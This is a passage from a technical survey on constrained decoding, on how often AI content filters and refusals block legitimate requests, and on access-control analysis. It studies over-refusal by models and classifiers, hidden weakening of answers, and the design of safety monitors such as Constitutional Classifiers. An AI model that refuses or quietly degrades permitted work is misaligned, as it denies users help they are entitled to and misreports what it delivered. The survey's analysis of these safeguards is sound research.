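$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g') - \log r.$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. Neither term on the right side can be negative, so training that brings $a'$ close to $g$ makes the accepted texts more faithful and the rejections rarer.

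In one experiment, Google's Gemma-2B model had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing". Without training, one text in 435 passed. After training with 800,000 sampled texts, 41.6% passed, or about one in 2.4. In another experiment, GPT-2 had to give a happy ending to a story with a sad beginning. Training with up to 1.5 million samples raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. The training serves only one constraint. Counting only sampled texts, including those used in training, the trained "amazing" model needs fewer samples than the untrained one after about 1,850 passing outputs.

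Prompting the model to include the word "amazing" takes much less computation and also raises the pass rate. But the word then appeared mostly near the beginning, and the texts resembled one another more. This may not matter to users who need a single valid text, but it would to someone generating test cases for a program, because a narrow set of tests misses faults.

*GrammarRL* (2026) also trains the model, but it keeps the mask on and rewards complete outputs, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training therefore favours high-scoring outputs, which may differ from the ones $g$ favours.

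### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Even a decoder that samples from $g$ perfectly may do badly if the format leaves no room for the reasoning needed to reach an answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which started a long argument about this, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The models generally reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON or a similar format. On school-level maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when told only to answer in JSON and 23% when told to use particular fields, although the second figure varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Strict formats sometimes helped on classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list.

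Part of the loss came from the order in which the model wrote its output. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several words. With the setting that guarantees valid JSON, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. Because the model writes from left to right, it couldn't use that reasoning to reach the answer. Stricter constraints also don't always make results worse. With GPT-4o mini, a newer setting that enforced the exact fields scored higher than the looser JSON setting on all three reasoning tasks, and higher than free text on the last-letter task.

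Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. According to the blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, the company argued that the drop for one model, Llama 3 8B, came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of another language model to extract the answers. The post accepts this argument but still concludes that structured output can hurt performance.

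*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a restrictive grammar to harm performance in one case. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits the depth of its computation per token. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must compute the whole answer in a single step. The paper proves that a model restricted this way can't decide in general whether a path leads from one point of a directed network to another, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different are the same. A suitable model can solve the problem if it has room for intermediate steps. The proof covers only formats with finitely many possible answers, and it doesn't show how much a particular model loses on a particular task.

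CRANE therefore leaves the reasoning unmasked and applies the mask only between two markers, such as `<<` and `>>`. On maths problems that require a formula as the answer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 29% right both when the mask covered the whole output and when it reasoned without a mask. With CRANE it got 38%. The reasoning raised the average output length from 27 tokens to 159.

This freedom weakens the guarantee. Under the full mask, 99% of that model's formulas were well formed, compared with 94% under CRANE. The model can be prompted to write the opening marker, but no mask forces it to. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a similar switch, which turns on the constraint when the model writes a trigger token.

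### Separating the request from the mask

Most of these comparisons change two things at once, since the prompt specifies a format and the decoder enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects in tests of ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the six open models, describing the format in the prompt without adding a mask lowered accuracy on maths, science and logic problems by 3.9 percentage points on average. Adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6 points.

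The next table gives results for seven of the models, averaged over several versions of the prompt. The last two columns show the change in percentage points from the free answer.

| Model | Accuracy, free answer (%) | Format requested | Requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
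| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The bound at the start of this section helps explain why the mask had so little effect in most rows. Once the prompt described the format, about 56% of the open models' outputs followed it without any mask. For a prompt with that rate, masking can lower a valid text's probability by at most 44% from its correct value. Lee and colleagues didn't include masking with a prompt that omits the format, because it produced incoherent text. Describing the format in the prompt is therefore a simple first fix, whatever method the decoder uses. ASAp and sequential Monte Carlo can therefore also recover only the smaller part of the loss in this setting.

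A mask can still greatly lower a model's score. When GPT-5.4 nano answered maths problems in XML, its score fell by 2.7 points if the prompt asked for the format and by 59.4 points if the decoder enforced it. Under the mask, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which is valid XML. The mask did no harm with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON.

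The older remedy of reasoning first also worked. When the open models answered freely and then put their answer into the required format in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and got significantly worse in 2. This roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting the models think privately before giving a single formatted answer improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11, but it did not restore the quality lost in writing tasks.

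For strong models, the 2024 claim looks out of date. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that the same technique can leave a strong model unaffected and severely harm a weaker one. It also cites another team's causal analysis, which found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. However, the evidence on closed models is thin, because Lee and colleagues tested only four, all small or fast versions, and used simple formats.

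They also warn against applying their results to constraints that encode correctness rather than presentation. The TypeScript checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested is such a constraint, and the checker itself caused the harm.

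## How much legitimate use do filters and refusals block?

Filters on harmful content sometimes block legitimate requests because they have to estimate whether an answer is harmful. No formal rule settles that question, whereas a parser can check exactly whether a text is valid JSON. Over-blocking means withholding an output or action that the policy's purpose would allow. For chat models, researchers usually call it over-refusal.

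*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes alignment from guardrails. Alignment trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Guardrails are separate filters, often classifiers, that check the model's inputs or outputs, and an operator can change them without retraining the model.

A model trained to refuse may reject a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, or give an answer too vague to use, but the user can at least explain and ask again. An input classifier checks a request before any answer exists, so it can block an alarming question that has a harmless answer. An output classifier checks the answer itself, but it may cut the answer off partway and lose the rest, like a monitor that can only halt a program.

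*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates classifier blocks from the model's own refusals for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious. A classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less could therefore remove only about a quarter of these blocks and refusals.

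Errors from several layers also add up. If three layers each block a different 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block 1.5%.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a service receives a million requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
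| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 |
| Let through | 50 | 994,005 |

Of the 5,945 blocks, 4,995 are wrong, or about 84%. In general, if $b$ is the share of harmful requests, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the share of wrong blocks is

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+cb}.$$

Catching every harmful request would barely change the result, which would still be 83%. Cutting $f$ to 0.05% would bring it down to 34%.

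The 84% is a share of blocked requests, not of users. A harmless request still has only a 1 in 200 chance of being blocked, although these blocks are rarely spread evenly across users. A chemist or a security engineer will have far more harmless requests blocked than someone planning a holiday.

Test sets can hide this effect because they contain so many harmful prompts. XSTest, described below, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. On that set, the same filter would block about 190 prompts correctly and one wrongly, so about 99% of its blocks would be correct. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks filters by their average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocks that are correct. Because the share of correct blocks depends on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts, it also reports the share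 of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed, which can be applied to any mix. Artificial Analysis ran the tests in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the filters, but describes its analysis as independent.

Unit 42 compared three unnamed commercial platforms at their strictest settings, all using the same language model. It tested them with 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). The table shows what the input filters blocked. Its last column applies each platform's error rate to the 999,000 harmless requests in the example.

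| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Wrong blocks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 | 999 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 | 5,994 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 | 130,869 |

Platform 3 blocked two more attacks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were maths questions. Heavy over-blocking may therefore reflect a poor filter more than a cautious one. The tests date from before March 2025, and the harmless prompts came from four public datasets, so the last column is only illustrative.

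The output filters wrongly blocked two harmless answers across all three platforms. Unit 42 attributes this low number to the model's alignment. However, if the model refuses a harmless question, the refusal passes the output filter and isn't counted as a filter error.

### Test sets and their graders

XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, tests whether models refuse safe prompts that contain words common in unsafe requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It also includes unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, extended the idea to a larger set of prompts in ten sensitive categories.

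Both sets are now several years old, and current models rarely fail the easier one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared six models, drawing on a pool of 7,664 prompts from public sets, 5,914 of them labelled harmless. It counted a response as a refusal only when the verdicts were unanimous that the model had refused in its own words. By that count, refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, and from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts meant to provoke refusals. Neither range measures how often ordinary users are refused, because the designers of these sets chose prompts that models were likely to get wrong.

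Results also depend on who grades the answers and what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 safe ones from XSTest. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both of the latter counted as refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had human raters count a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user asked for, and also used GPT-5.1 as an automated judge.

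*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a yes-or-no test for direct refusals, with phrases such as "I'm not allowed to answer that question", and a five-point scale. The scale runs from a direct answer to a refusal that also covers safe, related requests. Its second level covers replies that leave out key details or decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative. A model that learned to replace apologies with vague answers would do better on the yes-or-no test but might not improve on the scale.

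Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's rate of refusing harmless requests was among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic also reported that, on cybersecurity tasks in its programming tool, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

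Such statements may cover only one layer of a system. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low over-refusal by the model on topics such as usage policy and user wellbeing, yet Fable 5's classifiers intervened in up to 5% of sessions at launch. The Opus 5 card is likewise compatible with the finding that a classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, because the two concern different prompts and partly different layers.

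No fixed set of prompts can include the requests that users have stopped making. Live block rates are even more misleading, because they can fall when blocked users leave. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them from biologists, and its filter blocks half of the biologists' requests and nothing else. The block rate is 0.5%. If nine in ten of the biologists' requests then move to another service, the filter blocks 50 of the remaining 99,100, and the rate falls to 0.05% even though the filter is no better. To notice this, a developer would have to track the number of requests from each group as well as the number of blocks.

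Most of these sets also consist of single prompts. Artificial Analysis lists long conversations and tool calls among the things future filter tests should cover. Outsiders can also deliberately cause a filter to block other people's legitimate requests.

### Constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations of both kinds, and the filters learn from them. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal.

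One classifier checks the user's input. A second estimates, after every token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. This is stricter than enforcing a safety property, where the monitor can wait until a violation is certain. Because the second classifier relies on a prediction, the system may stop an answer that would have stayed harmless.

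An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused far too much. A later version blocked over 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. It also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

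*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces the successor, which works in two stages. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks every exchange with almost no extra computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the question and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores.

In the base-rate example, a second check could greatly reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose it examines the 5,945 blocked requests and upholds the block on 95% of the harmful ones and only 5% of the harmless ones. About 903 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones would stay blocked, so the share of blocks that are wrong would fall from 84% to 22%, but 47 or 48 more harmful requests would get through. This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham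 and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

They also changed the training so that the classifier doesn't have to predict whether a conversation will turn harmful. If two conversations begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the classifier towards a 50% estimate for the shared beginning. The new method lets the probe rate the beginning as harmless and flag the harm later. It also averages scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged.

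The next table compares the systems, with computation shown relative to the first row. A vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the test's forbidden questions.

| System | Added computation (first row = 100) | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
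| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation and a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop from the original system. That comparison uses the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. In the paper's table, however, the older design refuses only 0.073% of traffic, so the final design's rate is about a third lower, and two intermediate designs refuse less than the final one. The new architecture clearly reduced the computation needed and made the system harder to break, but much of the fall in refusals seems to come from something else, perhaps new thresholds or a different sample of traffic.

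Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate over a month in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the filter's decisions are recorded but not enforced. Users therefore can't react to the filter, which avoids part of the problem with live block rates. The rate covers all flagged queries, including harmful ones, so at most 500 queries per million would be wrongly blocked, about a tenth of the number in the base-rate example. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so refusing all of that traffic would have blocked about a hundred times as many queries.

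### Alternatives to a bare refusal

OpenAI introduced *safe completions* with GPT-5 in August 2025. Older training taught models to either comply or refuse, depending on the request. The newer method instead scores the answer. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for serious breaches, and rewards the rest according to how helpful they are. If somebody asks which cleaning products produce poisonous gas when mixed, a model can list what to keep apart and what to do after an accident, and leave out anything that would help to produce the gas on purpose. It can do this without inferring whether the person is worried or malicious.

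Partial answers work less well when the dangerous detail is also the useful one. Anthropic gives the example of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The skill needed to design them could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A general introduction is of little use to a researcher who needs the design.

Another option is to hand the request to a less capable model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user was told. The user still gets an answer this way, but it may be worse. If only the stronger model can do the task, the user is no better off than with a refusal.

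Anthropic has kept this arrangement in its later releases. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 did. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos, so the outcome may depend on who makes the request.

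A hand-over also needs to be visible, because a user who doesn't know that an answer was weakened can't rephrase the question or take it elsewhere. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that, after an outcry, the company switched to an open hand-over within two days. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as frustrating but consistent and objected to the hidden ones.

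Passing prompts to another model complicates testing, even when it is done openly. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

An appeal lets the user ask a person or a slower system to reconsider a block. It works like the second stage of a classifier, but it corrects only the blocks that someone contests. For agents, a guard can sometimes correct a step instead of blocking it.

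### Is over-blocking a fair price?

When the possible harm is catastrophic, a filter may be acceptable even if 84% of the requests it blocks are harmless. In the base-rate example, the filter blocks 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so it is worth having if letting one harmful request through is more than 5.3 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Almost everyone would put that ratio far higher for a request that could help somebody build a biological weapon. Artificial Analysis likewise recommends tolerating more false alarms in systems where a single miss may be unacceptable, and fewer on a social platform.

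Without a strict filter, a developer may not release a model at all. Before Fable 5, Anthropic had given only a small group of partners access to a model of this class. It said its priority was to release Fable safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". By its figures, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, so users in those sessions got a model they might not otherwise have had.

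This argument justifies having a filter more easily than it justifies a particular setting. For every million requests in the example, moving from Platform 2 to Platform 3 in Unit 42's comparison would stop about 16 more harmful requests and block about 125,000 more harmless ones. That would be worthwhile only if missing one harmful request were at least as bad as wrongly blocking about 7,700 harmless ones. The test included only 123 jailbreaks, so even the gain of 16 could be due to chance. Blocking may also deter a student with a passing question more than an attacker, who can rephrase the request and try again.

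Blocking legitimate requests can also do serious harm. It may keep a security team from finding a flaw before attackers do, or slow down work on a gene therapy. If nobody estimates this harm, a developer can't tell a necessary precaution from a badly tuned filter.

Fable's history supports measuring how much legitimate use its safeguards block. Just after the launch, Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the September version partly as a response to customers' complaints about safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 then had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1,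 with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. No outside test confirms this, but if it is true, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks added little protection.

The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so a fall in blocks may not mean an equal fall in errors. In the same card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most biology questions by design. The classifier could therefore block a student's question about cell division as intended, and this would still be over-blocking, because preventing biological weapons doesn't require withholding the answer. Finding such cases requires comparing what the filter blocked with the purpose of the policy.

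Identifying false positives requires keeping the requests. Anthropic now stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. Some independent evaluators withheld their private test prompts from Fable 5 because of this policy.

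## How does access control check that permitted actions stay possible?

An access-control system, unlike a content filter, applies exact rules about who may do what, so its designers can sometimes prove that a permitted action will stay possible.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as an access matrix. The matrix has a row for each *subject*, which is a user or program, and a column for each *object* that subjects act on, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's *rights* to that object, each of which permits one kind of action, such as reading.

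By default, most systems deny any action that no rule allows. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, applies this to software agents with a gateway that blocks every tool call until a policy allows it.

### Can a right leak?

The matrix changes as people create and share files. Harrison and colleagues describe these changes as commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, subjects or objects. In one example, Sam creates a file called Code and gives Joe the right to execute it.

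A command *leaks* a right $r$ if it puts $r$ into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting configuration is *safe* for $r$ if no sequence of commands can lead to such a leak. Sam's gift to Joe is a leak by this definition, even though Sam intended it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking safety, so that the check covers only what everyone else could do.

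No algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof builds a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state, so deciding safety would solve the halting problem.

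Safety is decidable if each command performs only one operation, but this rules out most realistic systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 paper's analysis of this case. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which probably means the worst cases take exponential time. The general result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe.

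A system whose matrix is empty and whose commands never add a right is safe for every right, although nobody can do anything.

### Will the right people keep their access?

*Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2005) adds tests that such a system can fail. It studies trust management, in which several parties issue policy statements and can delegate decisions to one another. For example, a company might let its personnel department decide who counts as a manager. The company doesn't control every future statement, so it needs to know what could happen if others make changes.

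Let $P$ be the current set of statements and $\mathrm{Reach}(P)$ the states that permitted changes can lead to, including $P$ itself. Let $A(P')$ be the people with access to a resource in state $P'$, and $E(P')$ the company's employees.

| Question | Formal statement, with $P'$ in $\mathrm{Reach}(P)$ | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple safety: could Eve get access? | $\exists P':\ \text{Eve} \in A(P')$ | no |
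| Simple availability: does Alice always have access? | $\forall P':\ \text{Alice} \in A(P')$ | yes |
| Liveness: could everyone lose access? | $\exists P':\ A(P') = \emptyset$ | no |
| Containment: is everyone with access an employee? | $\forall P':\ A(P') \subseteq E(P')$ | yes |

"Liveness" has another meaning in this table. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, "somebody always has access" is a safety property, because a single moment when nobody has access violates it permanently. It can also hold even if nobody ever uses the access.

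In an example from Li and colleagues, managers have access to a resource and may pass it on to other employees. Alice, a manager, has given access to Bob, a programmer. If nobody can remove managers, Alice always has access, so there is always someone who can use the resource. Bob could still lose his access, because Alice can withdraw it. If the personnel department can remove managers, removing Alice also cancels Bob's access, and then nobody can use the resource.

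The first three questions can be answered in polynomial time, at most proportional to the cube of the policy's size. In these policy languages, adding a statement never takes away anyone's access. To check availability or liveness, an algorithm deletes every statement that others could withdraw, then checks who still has access. For simple safety, it adds everything that others could add, using a finite set of statements to represent the infinitely many possible ones. This works because the limits on changes are fixed in advance, whereas in the 1976 model each command depends on the current matrix.

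Containment, such as whether everyone with access is an employee, is harder to check because a new statement can add either an employee or a person with access, so checking only the smallest and largest states is not enough. The check still takes polynomial time in the simplest language, which has only direct membership and inclusion of one role in another. It becomes coNP-complete if a role can be the overlap of two others, and PSPACE-complete if a role can include "everyone chosen by a manager". With both features, containment remains decidable, but a counterexample may be exponentially large.

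In a containment question, it also matters which group must contain the other. A policy that gives nobody access satisfies "everyone with access is an employee" but violates "every manager has access" if the company has a manager. Li and colleagues consider simple safety unnatural because a company would have to list everyone who must never get access.

### A payment that nobody can finish

Even if the right people keep their permissions, they may be unable to finish a job together. Suppose three different people must prepare, approve and pay an invoice, and the team has these permissions:

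| | Prepare | Approve | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cal | no | no | yes |

Ann asks to prepare the payment. A monitor that checks each request alone grants it, because she has permission and nobody has done another step yet. But now nobody can approve the payment, because only Ann has permission to approve it and she can't do two steps. The monitor has enforced every rule correctly, yet the payment can't be completed, much as a token mask can lead a decoder into a dead end. If Ben prepares the payment instead, Ann can approve it and Cal can pay.

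An availability check would miss this problem, because Ann never loses her permission to approve. The obstacle is the rule that links the steps. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) calls a rule about one step an authorisation and a rule about two or more steps a constraint.

A workflow has a set $S$ of steps, a set $U$ of users, a list $A \subseteq S \times U$ of authorisations and a set $C$ of constraints. A plan $\pi: S \to U$ assigns a user to each step. It is valid if $(s, \pi(s)) \in A$ for every step $s$ and the plan meets every constraint in $C$. The *workflow satisfiability problem* is to decide whether a valid plan exists. The payment team has exactly one valid plan, in which Ben prepares, Ann approves and Cal pays.

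A yes means only that the payment is reachable. To keep it reachable at every step, a monitor has to look ahead. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, describe how it can do this:

1. When someone asks to do a step, treat that person as the only one authorised for it.
2. Do the same for each completed step and the person who did it.
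3. Solve the satisfiability problem again, and grant the request only if a valid plan remains.

This monitor refuses Ann's request to prepare and grants Ben's. In this team, Ann's permission to prepare can never contribute to a finished payment, although it looks useful in the table.

### How hard the check is

Workflow satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. It remains NP-hard when the only constraints require two steps to have different users. The proof starts from map colouring, where neighbouring regions must have different colours. Each region becomes a step and each colour becomes a user, and the steps for neighbouring regions must have different users, so a valid plan corresponds to a valid colouring.

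Real workflows usually have few steps, even in organisations with many users. With 10 steps and 100 users there are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, possible plans. But a rule such as "different people must prepare and approve" depends only on which steps share a user. An algorithm can go through the 115,975 ways to group ten steps and discard those that break a constraint. For each remaining grouping, it checks whether every group can be matched to a different user who is authorised for all the steps in that group. This matching is quick even with many users.

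The problem is then *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning the running time can grow steeply with the number of steps but only polynomially with the rest of the input. According to *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013), this holds if every constraint requires two steps to have either the same user or different users. With arbitrary constraints, the problem is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable. A rule such as "the approver must be the preparer's manager" is harder to handle because it depends on who the users are.

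A monitor that looks ahead has to repeat this check whenever someone requests a step. Some methods save time by approximating, but this can cause over-blocking. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes one method for building monitors that never let a case get stuck but may be too restrictive. The method can also report that no suitable monitor exists when one does.

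### When somebody is away

If any one of the three people on the payment team is absent, no valid plan remains. A workflow is *statically resilient* for a budget of $t$ absences if, for every set $\Delta$ of at most $t$ absent users, a valid plan exists that uses only the remaining users. With the original team, the payment workflow is resilient only for $t = 0$.

Adding Dee, who may do any of the three steps, makes the team resilient for one absence:

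| Absent | Prepares | Approves | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | Dee | Cal |
| Ben | Dee | Ann | Cal |
| Cal | Ben | Ann | Dee |
| Dee | Ben | Ann | Cal |

Static resiliency assumes that everyone knows who is absent before the work starts. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (Fong, 2018) explains two stricter versions as games between the team and an opponent who removes people. In *decremental* resiliency, people can leave between steps and don't come back. The payment team can still cope with one such absence if it doesn't give Dee a step until it has to. If Dee prepares the payment while everyone is present and Ann then leaves, nobody can approve it.

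In *dynamic* resiliency, people return, but different people may be absent at each step. The team fails this test even with one absence at a time. If Ben is away on the first day, either Ann or Dee has to prepare the payment. If the one who didn't prepare it is away on the second day, nobody can approve it. In practice the team could wait a day, but in the game somebody must do the next step in every round, so a delay counts as a failure.

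Fong proves that checking static resiliency is $\Pi_2^p$-complete. This is probably harder than checking workflow satisfiability, because the algorithm must find a plan for every possible set of absences. The decremental and dynamic versions are PSPACE-complete. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) proves that resiliency problems become fixed-parameter tractable if the constraints don't depend on who the users are. Fong warns that an algorithm that is fast only when few people are absent may not help a large organisation, where 5% of the staff can be a lot of people.

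### Finding rules that block too much

Policy analysers translate access rules into logical formulas and pass them to a solver. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes two such tools. Zelkova, used by AWS, can check whether one policy permits everything another does, and a newer tool analyses several types of AWS policy together.

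Many cloud tools look for the opposite fault, excess permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) describes auditing tools, including AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, that report them after deployment. According to *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025), the Access Analyzer can also write a minimal policy based on a user's recent activity, but the policy may be too strict. For instance, if the activity log covers three months, an accountant could lose a permission needed only at the end of the year.

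AWS designed the policy language Cedar to make such analysis easier. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that a request succeeds only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Cedar's translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable, so in principle the solver can correctly answer every question it covers. *Cedar* (2024) gives an example in which a rewritten policy accepts fewer requests than the original. The analysis can show the policy's author a specific request that the original allows and the rewrite denies.

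A permit rule can be useless for two reasons. Its own conditions may contradict each other, as in "approve invoices that are under €500 and over €1,000". Or another rule may always override it, as when one rule lets Cal pay invoices but another forbids payments by anyone outside a certain department, and Cal isn't in it. Finding an overridden rule requires checking all the rules together. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes a validation mode that checks agent policies this way for rules that are ineffective, too permissive or too restrictive.

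A solver can prove that a rule never grants anything, but it can't know whether a rule that grants something grants enough. For that, somebody has to state which requests the policy must allow. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use three kinds of test for a policy $P$. Let $\mathrm{sem}(P)$ be the set of requests it allows:

- A *ceiling* $C$ limits what the policy may allow. Within the scope of $C$, every request in $\mathrm{sem}(P)$ must also be in $\mathrm{sem}(C)$.
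- A *floor* $F$ lists requests that the policy must allow, so $\mathrm{sem}(F) \subseteq \mathrm{sem}(P)$.
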